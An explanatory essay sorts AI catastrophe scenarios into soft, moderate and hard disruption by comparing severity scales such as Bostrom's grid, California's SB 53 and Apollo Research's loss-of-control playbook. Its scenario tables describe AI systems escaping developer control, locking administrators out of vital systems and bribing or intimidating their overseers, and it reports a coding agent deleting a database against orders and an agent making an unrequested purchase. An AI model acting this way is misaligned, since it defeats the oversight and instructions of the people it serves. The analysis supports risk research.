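# Soft, Moderate and Hard Disruption: Classifying Global Catastrophic Scenarios from AI by Severity

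## Catastrophe, disruption and scenario: the basic terms

Accounts of what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to society range from a bad decade for some workers to human extinction. Sorting these outcomes by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, gives three classes. Soft disruption is widespread harm or change that existing political, economic and military institutions absorb and can correct by ordinary means. Moderate disruption changes who holds power, wealth or military advantage, or does damage that institutions cannot absorb, but people can still change course with great difficulty. Hard disruption is worldwide loss of life, or of human control over the future, from which people could not realistically recover. These names are working labels, not an established standard.

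*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a UK Government Office for Science study for officials planning around AI, includes two futures that span much of the range of severity. In "Slow Burn", technical progress slows after 2028, organisations give AI systems limited freedom to act, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors. In "Take-Off", the leading systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive work from 2029 onwards, while the United States and China race each other and neglect safety. These systems have acquired concealed goals during training and have significant control over critical systems. Governments could respond to "Slow Burn" with familiar tools such as retraining and unemployment benefit, but it is much less clear what they could do about "Take-Off".

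### From risk to severity

People call both of these futures "AI risks", but the term describes neither well. On a common analysis, a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, so very different prospects can have the same risk. A 50% chance that two million people lose their jobs and a 0.1% chance that a billion people lose theirs both give an expected loss of one million jobs, but they call for different preparations.

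The word also suggests that a probability is available. For job losses, there are at least hiring records and the history of earlier technologies to draw on. "Take-Off" has no track record, which puts it close to what the Government Office for Science calls deep uncertainty, a condition that more data and calculation do not resolve.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger observed that public debate clusters around either mild risks, such as unemployment, or extinction at the hands of a superintelligent AI fixated on some random goal. The debate tends to overlook the risks in between.

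In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He arranged scope and intensity in a grid of six cells and left probability as a separate dimension that the grid does not show. Scope could be personal, local or global. Intensity could be endurable, so that the victims recover or find ways of coping, or terminal, so that it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. The endurable category is broad enough to include major global recessions, a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, though Bostrom added that an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor minor.

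Eleven years later, he enlarged the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He renamed intensity "severity" and added a trivial grade to it, replaced "terminal" with "crushing", and added two rows for effects on later generations. His examples are as follows.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (all or almost all future generations) | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
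| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

The top right-hand cell contains the definition most later writers use. An existential catastrophe either ends intelligent life from Earth prematurely or permanently destroys most of its potential for a desirable future. Extinction is therefore only one form of it. Bostrom lists three others: humanity might stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects.

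According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, the US Congress defined existential risk more narrowly in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship that ruled through AI would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's. Hard disruption, which includes the loss of human control over the future, follows the broader usage.

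"Global catastrophe" is a looser term. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, apply it to risks that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, as wars and plagues have done more than once. Writers who define it numerically use different thresholds. According to the scholarly review *Extinction of the human species*, the term has no single precise definition but generally refers to serious damage to human well-being across the world, and only some such catastrophes would end in extinction.

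"Disruption" is an even broader term, because it includes changes that kill nobody. A soft disruption need not be a catastrophe at all. A global catastrophe that caused great losses but from which humanity could recover would normally count as moderate.

To explain why a single cell of the grid deserves so much attention, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving one per cent could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. A billion years with a billion people alive at any time makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives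 of a century each.

That conclusion depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Someone who gives more weight to people now living will see much less difference in how bad the two wars are, and will have less reason to treat the top corner as a separate class.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, also objects to the ranking, because the typology excludes genocide from existential risk by definition, as "local", and puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. This seems unfair as a criticism of the grid alone, since the grid classifies harms by who suffers and how badly, and Bostrom never suggests that genocide is tolerable. But he also draws a rule of thumb from the grid, "maxipok", which tells people acting for humanity as a whole to maximise the probability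 of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome short of existential catastrophe. The objection has considerable force when the grid is used to set priorities in this way.

The vertical axis is also flawed because it combines two measures. As *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out, personal, local and global describe how far a harm reaches in space, while the generational rows describe how far it reaches in time. The annihilation of a people is both local and permanent, but a single axis cannot record both. This matters a lot for AI, because an arrangement that harms relatively few people may still be impossible to undo. It is therefore better to assess persistence, meaning how hard a harm is to stop or reverse once it has begun, separately.

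### What a scenario is

Much of the material classified here consists of scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. A forecast, by contrast, makes a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, and events can prove it wrong. The Government Office for Science offers five scenarios for 2030 and explicitly declines to estimate how likely any of them is.

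The five scenarios would be hard to turn into forecasts. They leave out any policy response from the British government, because officials are supposed to test policies against them, but a real government would presumably respond to most of the events they describe. The real future may also combine parts of several scenarios, or move from one to another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent.

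The method comes from a 2023 exercise that drew on more than 70 experts. The team began with "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and remain highly uncertain. It chose five: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each one, it drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 (2⁵) possible combinations. The team then tested each outcome against every other and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts voted on those and kept five.

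They voted for the five futures that seemed most diverse and informative, and were not asked to pick the most probable ones. The set is therefore not a sample of likely outcomes, and a future's inclusion doesn't mean it has a one-in-five chance of happening.

For the 2026 edition, the team separated labour displacement from adoption because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. There are now six critical uncertainties, each scored from one to five. The narratives fall into three groups, according to whether technical progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. However, pace does not determine severity. For example, "Slow Burn" has the lowest possible capability score, but so does a scenario in which security measures struggle to contain many of the harms.

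Even that lowest score stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. AI systems can already pass professional examinations in law and medicine and write working software from plain-language instructions, although they still fail at unexpected tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that by February 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks of roughly 12 hours about half the time. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

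### Earlier ways of sorting AI futures

Researchers have been sorting AI futures for some time, but seldom by severity. Turchin and Denkenberger classified several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster. "Narrow" AI may be superhuman in one field but cannot improve itself. "Young" AI is somewhat above human level and can improve itself, but must still fight for its survival. "Mature" AI has already taken over the Earth. The causes range from human error and terrorism, through AI with the wrong goals, to situations such as arms races, where several parties each act rationally but produce a result none of them wanted.

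Severity hardly varies in their table because they define catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation. Still, they usefully identify a route to catastrophe at every level of AI power. A computer virus with some narrow AI could not outthink anybody in general, but it could cause a catastrophe if it affected even a few of the systems that control nuclear weapons. It would therefore be a mistake to pair weak AI with soft disruption and strong AI with hard disruption.

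Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort by cause, and distinguish four sources of risk:

- Malicious use, where people set out to do harm with AI. The cause is intentional.
- An AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand over control. The cause is structural.
- Organisational risks, where complex systems and poor safety practice lead to accidents.
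- Rogue AIs, where people cannot control systems more intelligent than themselves. The cause lies inside the AI.

This is a good scheme for deciding what to do, because each source calls for a different remedy, such as restrictions on access for the first and international coordination for the second. It is little help in judging how bad things might get. Hendrycks and colleagues place mass unemployment, automated warfare and the eventual displacement of humanity all under the AI race. Malicious use covers a similar range, from the 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, to the engineered pandemic they fear, which could kill millions, perhaps billions. Any one of the four sources could lead to more than one class of disruption.

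*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) offers the scheme closest to a scale of disruption, sorting by depth of social change. Its central concept is "practically irreversible change", defined as change that no motivated group could reverse, given the will, knowledge and resources available by the time it has occurred. Such changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their period).

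Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. This might need no further technical advance, only wider use of existing surveillance tools or of autonomous weapons such as drone swarms. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

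Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels do not translate directly into soft, moderate and hard. Nuclear weapons are at the lowest level, yet Bostrom counted all-out nuclear war among the earliest existential risks with a substantial probability. Electricity is one level higher. They consider it so irreversible that trying to do without it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, but hardly anyone regards its arrival as a disaster. A hard disruption must therefore cause people a vast, permanent loss as well as irreversible change.

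## Severity measured in deaths, money and persistence

Published thresholds for a catastrophe vary widely. An AI accident that kills 51 people can meet the definition in Californian law, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic would not call an earthquake that killed 10,000 a global catastrophe. The thresholds differ partly because a legislature needs one that companies can plan around, while Bostrom and Cirkovic wanted to define a field of study. They also differ because there are different ways of comparing lives with money, and because some harms have no price.

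### Ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars

Bostrom and Cirkovic count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, even if it spares some region of the world. An event that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage does not qualify. For disasters in between, they call their definition vague and see no need for an exact cut-off. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) uses only the upper figures as the definition, preceded by "roughly".

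Several past events have exceeded the upper point of 10 million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of them, which they call very partial, includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. World population and output recovered from all of these, so a death toll alone cannot separate a moderate disruption from a hard one.

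### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier" models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

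The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model takes one of a few listed actions. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these include helping someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm the model did not materially contribute to.

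Another California Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people and applied the billion dollars to damage to "rights in money or property". The final text halves the number of people and mentions only property. Dropping "rights in money" could matter a good deal for a cyberattack, which may cost businesses billions in lost trade without damaging their property.

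The single-incident rule has a larger effect. If an AI product did modest harm to each of ten million people over five years, the harm might not reach the threshold in any single incident, however large the total. SB 53 is a law about sudden events, so its definition is a poor general measure of severity.

Other legal definitions differ in more than their numerical thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, had a narrower test of causation, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer does. Since 2022, US federal law has defined global catastrophic risk without a figure, as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm civilisation or set it back on a global scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

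### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

The most detailed of the scales comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published the full rubric, which defines every level for ten kinds of harm. Four of the ten are listed below.

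| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most limited restrictions | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
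| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting up to millions | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion and above | Complete abolition of rights, or a global human rights catastrophe | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

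The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, harmful content, discrimination and privacy. If an event causes several kinds of harm, its severity is the highest level that any of them reaches.

Financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fall under no severity level, though disasters of this size are not rare. Hurricane Maria, which did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, is in this range.

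The top level is also very wide, running from a million deaths to the end of humanity, so it covers most of the range between a moderate disruption and the worst hard one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is lenient and contrast it with a forecasting tournament whose threshold was 800 million deaths. The width of that level matters when interpreting their headline result, that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

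The financial threshold is even easier to meet. A loss becomes catastrophic at $100 billion. World output in 2025 was about $111.3 trillion, or $305 billion a day, so the threshold is 0.09% of a year's output, or about eight hours' worth. Shared equally among eight billion people, it comes to $12.50 each. Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion is 9% of a year's output, or nearly 33 days' worth. A loss of $100 billion could ruin a small country, but it seems far too low a threshold for a global catastrophe.

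Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms in different columns of the same level may not be equally severe. They note that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, that experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it is easy to quantify, and that two experts may have imagined very different routes to the same level. The lower levels also group harms that few citizens of the affected country would consider equal. Election interference is a "minor" harm, alongside a loss of no more than $1 million, and an authoritarian takeover is on the same level as a loss of $100 million.

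### Apollo's three degrees of lost control

None of these scales measures persistence separately. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, try to measure it in their "Loss of Control Playbook". They cover only loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but their method could apply more widely.

Severity has its usual meaning in this scheme. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both stopping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and stopping the process it has already started. In the scheme's analogy, interrupting the harm means stopping a row of falling dominoes halfway, not standing the fallen ones up again. Interrupting harm is narrower than reversing it, because people might quickly stop a process that had already done permanent damage.

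They then distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. One AI coding system deleted an entire database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that acts on websites, bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
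- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the main example is human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2011, the department and its partners set thresholds for events of national importance. The threshold was $100 million in direct economic losses for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues use the higher figure, adjusted for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The upper line is existential catastrophe. They found no numerical threshold for it in the literature, so its position on their chart is only illustrative.

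Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what researchers have in mind when they write about losing control. They looked for passages that explained in causal detail how an outcome came about, and kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these described outcomes specifically enough to estimate their cost in money.

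| Outcome of the scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of $600 trillion for the lives lost and $487 trillion for all the world's wealth | $543.5 trillion |
| AI releases a lethal, highly contagious virus | Deaths of 25% to 35% of humanity at $50,000 each | $120 trillion |
| People shut down a runaway automated economy | 15% fall in world output, as in 1929–32 | $16.7 trillion |
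| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Two estimates of the cost of Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Security AI locks administrators out of vital systems | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion |
| Military AI sets off a conflict with China | Loss of 1% to 10% of world output | $5.5 trillion |
| Grid-management AI imposes blackouts | Value of the undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion |
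| Email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs of 2.74 million more anxiety cases | $6.32 billion a year |
| AI steals money to bribe and intimidate its overseers | "Billions of dollars" in the original story | $3 billion |

The four extinction scenarios count as strict loss of control and the other eight as bounded. None of the twelve counts as a deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover the mishaps of today's AI systems. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about losing control of AI have little reason to choose minor ones.

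#### The blackout estimate step by step

The blackout figure depends heavily on its assumptions. In Kalra and Boudreaux's original story, AI systems that manage electricity grids cut off customers to balance supply and demand, and the blackouts become longer and more frequent. Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months. The calculation is as follows.

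1. In 2023, electricity sales were 2,697 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the EU and 3,874 TWh in the United States, or 6,571 TWh together. Three months' sales are a quarter of that, about 1,643 TWh.
2. If 5% of demand goes unmet, the shortfall is 82.1 TWh, or 82.1 million megawatt-hours (MWh). At 15%, it is 246.4 million MWh.
3. Economists put a price on undelivered electricity, the "value of lost load". For an outage of 8 to 16 hours, it is about $10,000 to $15,000 per MWh.
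4. The low case is 82.1 million × $10,000, or $0.82 trillion. The high case is 246.4 million × $15,000, or $3.70 trillion.
5. The average of the two is $2.26 trillion.

Stix and colleagues round slightly differently and get $3.69 trillion for the high case. They also print the low case as "$0.82 billion", which is clearly a mistake for $0.82 trillion, the only one of the two figures that gives the average they report.

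Averaging raises the estimate slightly. With the middle value of each assumption, 10% of demand at $12,500 per MWh, the cost would be $2.05 trillion. A more serious problem is that the price per MWh comes from outages lasting less than a day, while the scenario lasts for months. The estimate also covers only electricity. In the scenario, some of the AI systems block human intervention and seize control of energy systems, and China threatens to intervene. The estimate includes no cost for these events, though they are what make this a scenario about losing control.

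#### One number for two axes

Stix and colleagues plot the 12 scenarios on a chart with severity on one axis and persistence on the other. Because the costs differ so widely, they convert them to a logarithmic score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62.

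They use the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. They explain that the scenarios seldom contain enough detail to price persistence separately, and that they believe the two are roughly equivalent for these 12. Every scenario must therefore fall on the diagonal, so the chart cannot show a low-cost harm that nobody can stop or an expensive one that ends within a day, which are the cases where a second axis would be useful. The definitions of severity and persistence are useful, but the chart in effect measures only cost.

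Stix and colleagues caution that the boundaries are inexact and that a scenario may cascade from one degree to the next. They add that the moment when people lost control may be hard to identify, particularly in advance, and that extinction may be over-represented among the 12 scenarios because it is unusually easy to quantify. They leave out human disempowerment, the loss of people's influence over their own future, because it is too uncertain for their method.

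That last omission affects even the scenarios that Stix and colleagues include. One of the four extinction scenarios comes from Dung's paper on the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Because Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, they count the scenario as extinction. The chart cannot show a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important.

### Four events on four scales

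Four hypothetical events show where the scales disagree. Suppose a frontier model has escaped its developer's control and causes each event in a single incident. For Apollo's scale, each death counts as $50,000, the value Stix and colleagues use in their pandemic scenario.

| Event | Bostrom and Cirkovic | SB 53 | MIT FutureTech | Apollo, by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant accident: 60 deaths, $40 million of damage | Not a global catastrophe | Catastrophic | Substantial | Deviation ($43 million) |
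| Power and payments outage: no deaths, $120 billion lost | In the vague zone | Catastrophic if over $1 billion of the loss is property | Catastrophic | Bounded ($120 billion) |
| Pandemic: 12 million deaths | Global catastrophe | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Bounded ($600 billion for the deaths alone) |
| Permanent end of free elections worldwide: no deaths, no measurable loss | Below both figures | Not catastrophic | Catastrophic | No price, so no place |

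The chemical accident counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but falls into Apollo's lowest class, along with the deleted database. The classifications differ because SB 53 is about what a company should foresee and prevent, which plainly includes an accident that kills 60 people, while Apollo's threshold is about what threatens a whole nation. A journalist could therefore call the same accident "catastrophic", using SB 53's term, or a "deviation", using Apollo's, and be technically correct either way.

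MIT FutureTech's scale puts the outage, which costs each person in the world an average of $15, on the same level as the pandemic, which kills about one person in 670. If 272 experts rate a risk as likely to be catastrophic, the rating alone doesn't show which of these they had in mind.

The pandemic is the only event that is catastrophic without qualification on all of the first three scales. On Apollo's scale, it falls in the bounded class, which also includes a $3 billion theft and a virus that kills a third of humanity. The class is too wide to be much help to anyone deciding what to prepare for, and Stix and colleagues expect later research to subdivide it.

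The four scales disagree most about the end of elections. It reaches the top of MIT FutureTech's scale because that scale has a column for democratic norms, but the figures in the other three don't count it. Bostrom and Cirkovic would probably consider this a fault in their figures, since they name worldwide tyrannies among the possible global catastrophes.

### Money as a proxy

Stix and colleagues make a reasonable case for measuring harm in dollars. Money is a common unit, estimates already exist for many kinds of disaster, and officials are used to it. Costs also tend to rise with severity and duration. Larger power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes cost more than smaller ones, and studies of blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises have found that longer ones tend to cost more. An explicit sum is also much easier to challenge than a bare judgement that an event would be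 "severe", because anyone can rework the blackout estimate and dispute the 5% or the $10,000.

Most of this evidence, however, compares disasters of the same kind. Although it supports the claim that a long blackout is worse than a short one, it does not support ranking a blackout against a war or a rigged election, which a general scale of severity has to do.

Comparing different kinds of harm requires an exchange rate between lives and money, and the scales imply very different rates. SB 53 treats 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage as equally sufficient, which implies $20 million per person. The same calculation gives $1 million per death for Bostrom and Cirkovic and $100,000 for the top level of MIT FutureTech's scale. Stix and colleagues use $50,000, a figure they take from the legal scholar Richard Posner. The invented pandemic, with its 12 million deaths, would cost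 $240 trillion at SB 53's rate and $0.6 trillion at the $50,000 rate.

A threshold that joins two harms with "or" implies only that both deserve attention, so it would be unfair to read all of these rates as considered opinions about what a life is worth. But people will treat two harms as comparable once a scale puts them in the same class, and the highest rate is 400 times the lowest, a difference too large to ignore.

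Measuring severity in dollars also gives more weight to harm when the victims own more. Hurricane Maria caused $90 billion in damage, which was equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output but would be about 0.3% of output for the United States as a whole. A dollar scale scores the loss the same in both cases, and it gives a lower score to a disaster that completely ruins a poorer place.

At the top end, money fails for a different reason, which is that it almost erases the gap between catastrophe and extinction that mattered so much to Parfit. The $600 trillion estimate for the lives lost in extinction implies 12 billion deaths at $50,000 each. With the eight billion people actually alive, it would be $400 trillion. Neither figure includes future generations, and the alternative method, adding up the world's wealth, counts only possessions that nobody would be left to own. As a result, extinction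 costs only about four and a half times as much as the virus that kills between a quarter and a third of humanity. On Apollo's logarithmic score, the virus gets 95.5 and extinction 100.

Some harms can't be measured in money. People who lose the right to vote, speak freely or remove their government may be no poorer for it, and a prosperous dictatorship might even count as an economic gain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Under that definition, the end of elections qualifies even if nobody dies and nobody puts a price on the loss. However, "severe disruption" leaves far more to judgement than a threshold of $10 trillion.

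How the scenarios were selected makes the problem worse. Of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues found, 28 were excluded because their outcomes were not concrete enough to price. Some were no doubt vague, but a scenario about the slow decay of self-government is much more likely to fail this test than one about a power cut. A chart of priced scenarios will therefore tend to make AI risks look more like power cuts than the literature does. The email assistant in the table was included only because someone could convert its effects into medical bills. In the original story, a large part of the population also comes to distrust other people, which the estimate leaves out.

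Money is most defensible as a measure of severity in the middle of the range, for events such as outages, thefts and trade disruptions, where most of the harm is economic and most of it ends. For those events, it would be sensible to keep the dollar figure and report deaths and political losses beside it instead of converting them to dollars. Stix and colleagues themselves suggest replacing dollars with either a score between 0 and 1 for the damage to each affected person's health or a measure of lost well-being. Either would probably measure severity better. Persistence would still need its own measure, such as how long people would take to stop the harm and what they would have to give up to do it.

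## What separates soft, moderate and hard disruption

No published scheme appears to sort AI scenarios into soft, moderate and hard disruption. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) divides AI disruption into three stages, based on how work changes rather than severity. In "augmentation", organisations use AI to speed up tasks inside workflows designed before AI. "Automation" follows, and in "reconstruction" companies rebuild workflows and whole markets so that people can delegate to machines and machines can interact with each other. Rothschild and colleagues expect the most consequential disruption at this last stage, but they also expect it to take time. A thorough but slow reorganisation of work might do little harm.

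Studies of catastrophe are closer to this classification. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes three paths for civilisation after a global catastrophe: extinction, survival without recovery, and recovery to something like the present. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates recoverable disruption from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but lose any meaningful influence over the future. Both works draw a line at recovery, and the same line separates moderate from hard disruption.

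Neither work divides the recoverable cases any further. The best published basis for doing so is Baum and Handoh's 2014 definition of global catastrophe, which Baum and Barrett prefer to death-toll thresholds. Under this definition, a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and changes its state significantly for the worse. A soft disruption stays within that resilience.

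### The four tests

Four questions decide the class of a disruption.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Reach | How much of the world does it affect? |
| Function | Do governments, markets and armed forces still do their work? |
| Power | Who holds power afterwards? |
| Reversal | Can people still reverse the outcome? |

Reach depends on how many people a disruption affects and how much of their lives it changes. Geographical spread alone is a misleading measure of reach. Baum and Barrett give the example of a terrorist attack at a tourist site that kills one visitor from each continent, which is global in a sense but small. Reach also determines whether the other answers apply to the whole world or only part of it, since a disruption that the world absorbs may overwhelm a single country.

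Function is about whether institutions absorb the disruption, not just survive it. A government absorbs a shock if it keeps enforcing laws and paying pensions, and can repair most of the damage by ordinary means. Ordinary means are tools it already has or can adopt through its normal procedures, such as retraining schemes, new safety laws and emergency central bank loans. Ruling by decree because parliament can no longer meet does not count.

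Who holds power needs a separate test, because institutions may keep working well while serving the wrong people. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI could lead to very bad outcomes, argues that a future controlled by AI, or by a small unelected group, would be bad even if everyone were materially well off. It adds that some safety measures could make such a future more likely, such as giving more control to a "good" AI or reserving advanced AI for a chosen few.

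A shift in power, wealth or military advantage counts only when it has gone so far that ordinary means can no longer correct it. An election moves power and a successful product moves wealth, but neither counts, because the losers can try again under the same rules.

A disruption is reversible if people can still reach an acceptable future, even if they cannot restore the past. No policy can bring back the dead, and many permanent changes, such as the spread of electricity, are not disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki write that recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technologies. People can also remain in control without supervising every action of every AI system, as long as they have a practical ability to shape the systems' objectives, challenge important decisions and revise the arrangements.

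In terms of these tests, the three classes are as follows:

- Soft: institutions absorb the disruption, however widespread it is, and whoever held power before still holds it or has lost it under the usual rules.
- Moderate: institutions cannot absorb the damage, or power, wealth or military advantage has moved beyond ordinary correction. People can still change course, but only at great cost, perhaps through war, revolution or decades of rebuilding.
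- Hard: the loss of life or of human control is worldwide, and there is no realistic way back.

A disruption is moderate rather than soft if it stops systems from functioning or causes a lasting shift of power. It is hard rather than moderate if it cannot be reversed.

### Speed, probability, cause and capability

AI researchers already use the terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" for a slow or fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The speed of a takeoff does not determine how severe the disruption is. A soft takeoff could end in hard disruption if people gradually lost control of the resulting systems, and a hard takeoff would not if they kept control.

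Experts associate speed with severity. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked people who work on AI or its risks to rate the impact and, separately, the likelihood of 47 possible features of the future. A fast takeoff received the highest impact rating, 88 out of 100, while a slow one received 20. Only 42 people completed the impact ratings, and some of them described their knowledge as basic.

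The most likely reason for the association is that speed leaves institutions less time to respond. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that if AI transforms the economy much faster than electricity did, entrepreneurs may struggle to find new uses for displaced labour, which they managed to do after earlier waves of automation. Speed can therefore change the result of the function test, but it doesn't determine it. For example, in the 2010 "flash crash", which Kilian and colleagues cite to illustrate unpredictable algorithms, the US stock market fell 600 points in five minutes but recovered most of the loss the same day.

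A slow process can also speed up. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, AI might erode human influence smoothly for years until sudden unrest or revolution interrupted it. An observer who judged severity by pace would then have to reclassify the whole episode as more severe, even though the unrest might let people regain their influence.

Probability is also a separate matter. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, a fast takeoff scored 88 for impact but 45 for likelihood, while the development of advanced AI in the United States or Europe scored 20 for impact and 78 for likelihood. The likelihood scores are not strictly probabilities. Participants rated three mutually exclusive periods for the arrival of advanced AI (within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, and later), and the average scores of 42, 66 and 43 add up to 151.

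In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin also rates scenarios for both severity and plausibility, using what he calls initial intuition and judgement. He rates war high in severity and moderate in plausibility. He rates stable worldwide totalitarianism moderate to high in severity and low in plausibility. He rates "decay", in which structural failures weaken society without a single great disaster, moderate to low in severity and high in plausibility.

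Martin defines severity as the chance that a scenario, if it happened, would lead to an existential catastrophe, which makes it a second probability. A war certain to kill 100 million people but unable to end civilisation would score very low on severity, even though it would be near the top of the moderate class.

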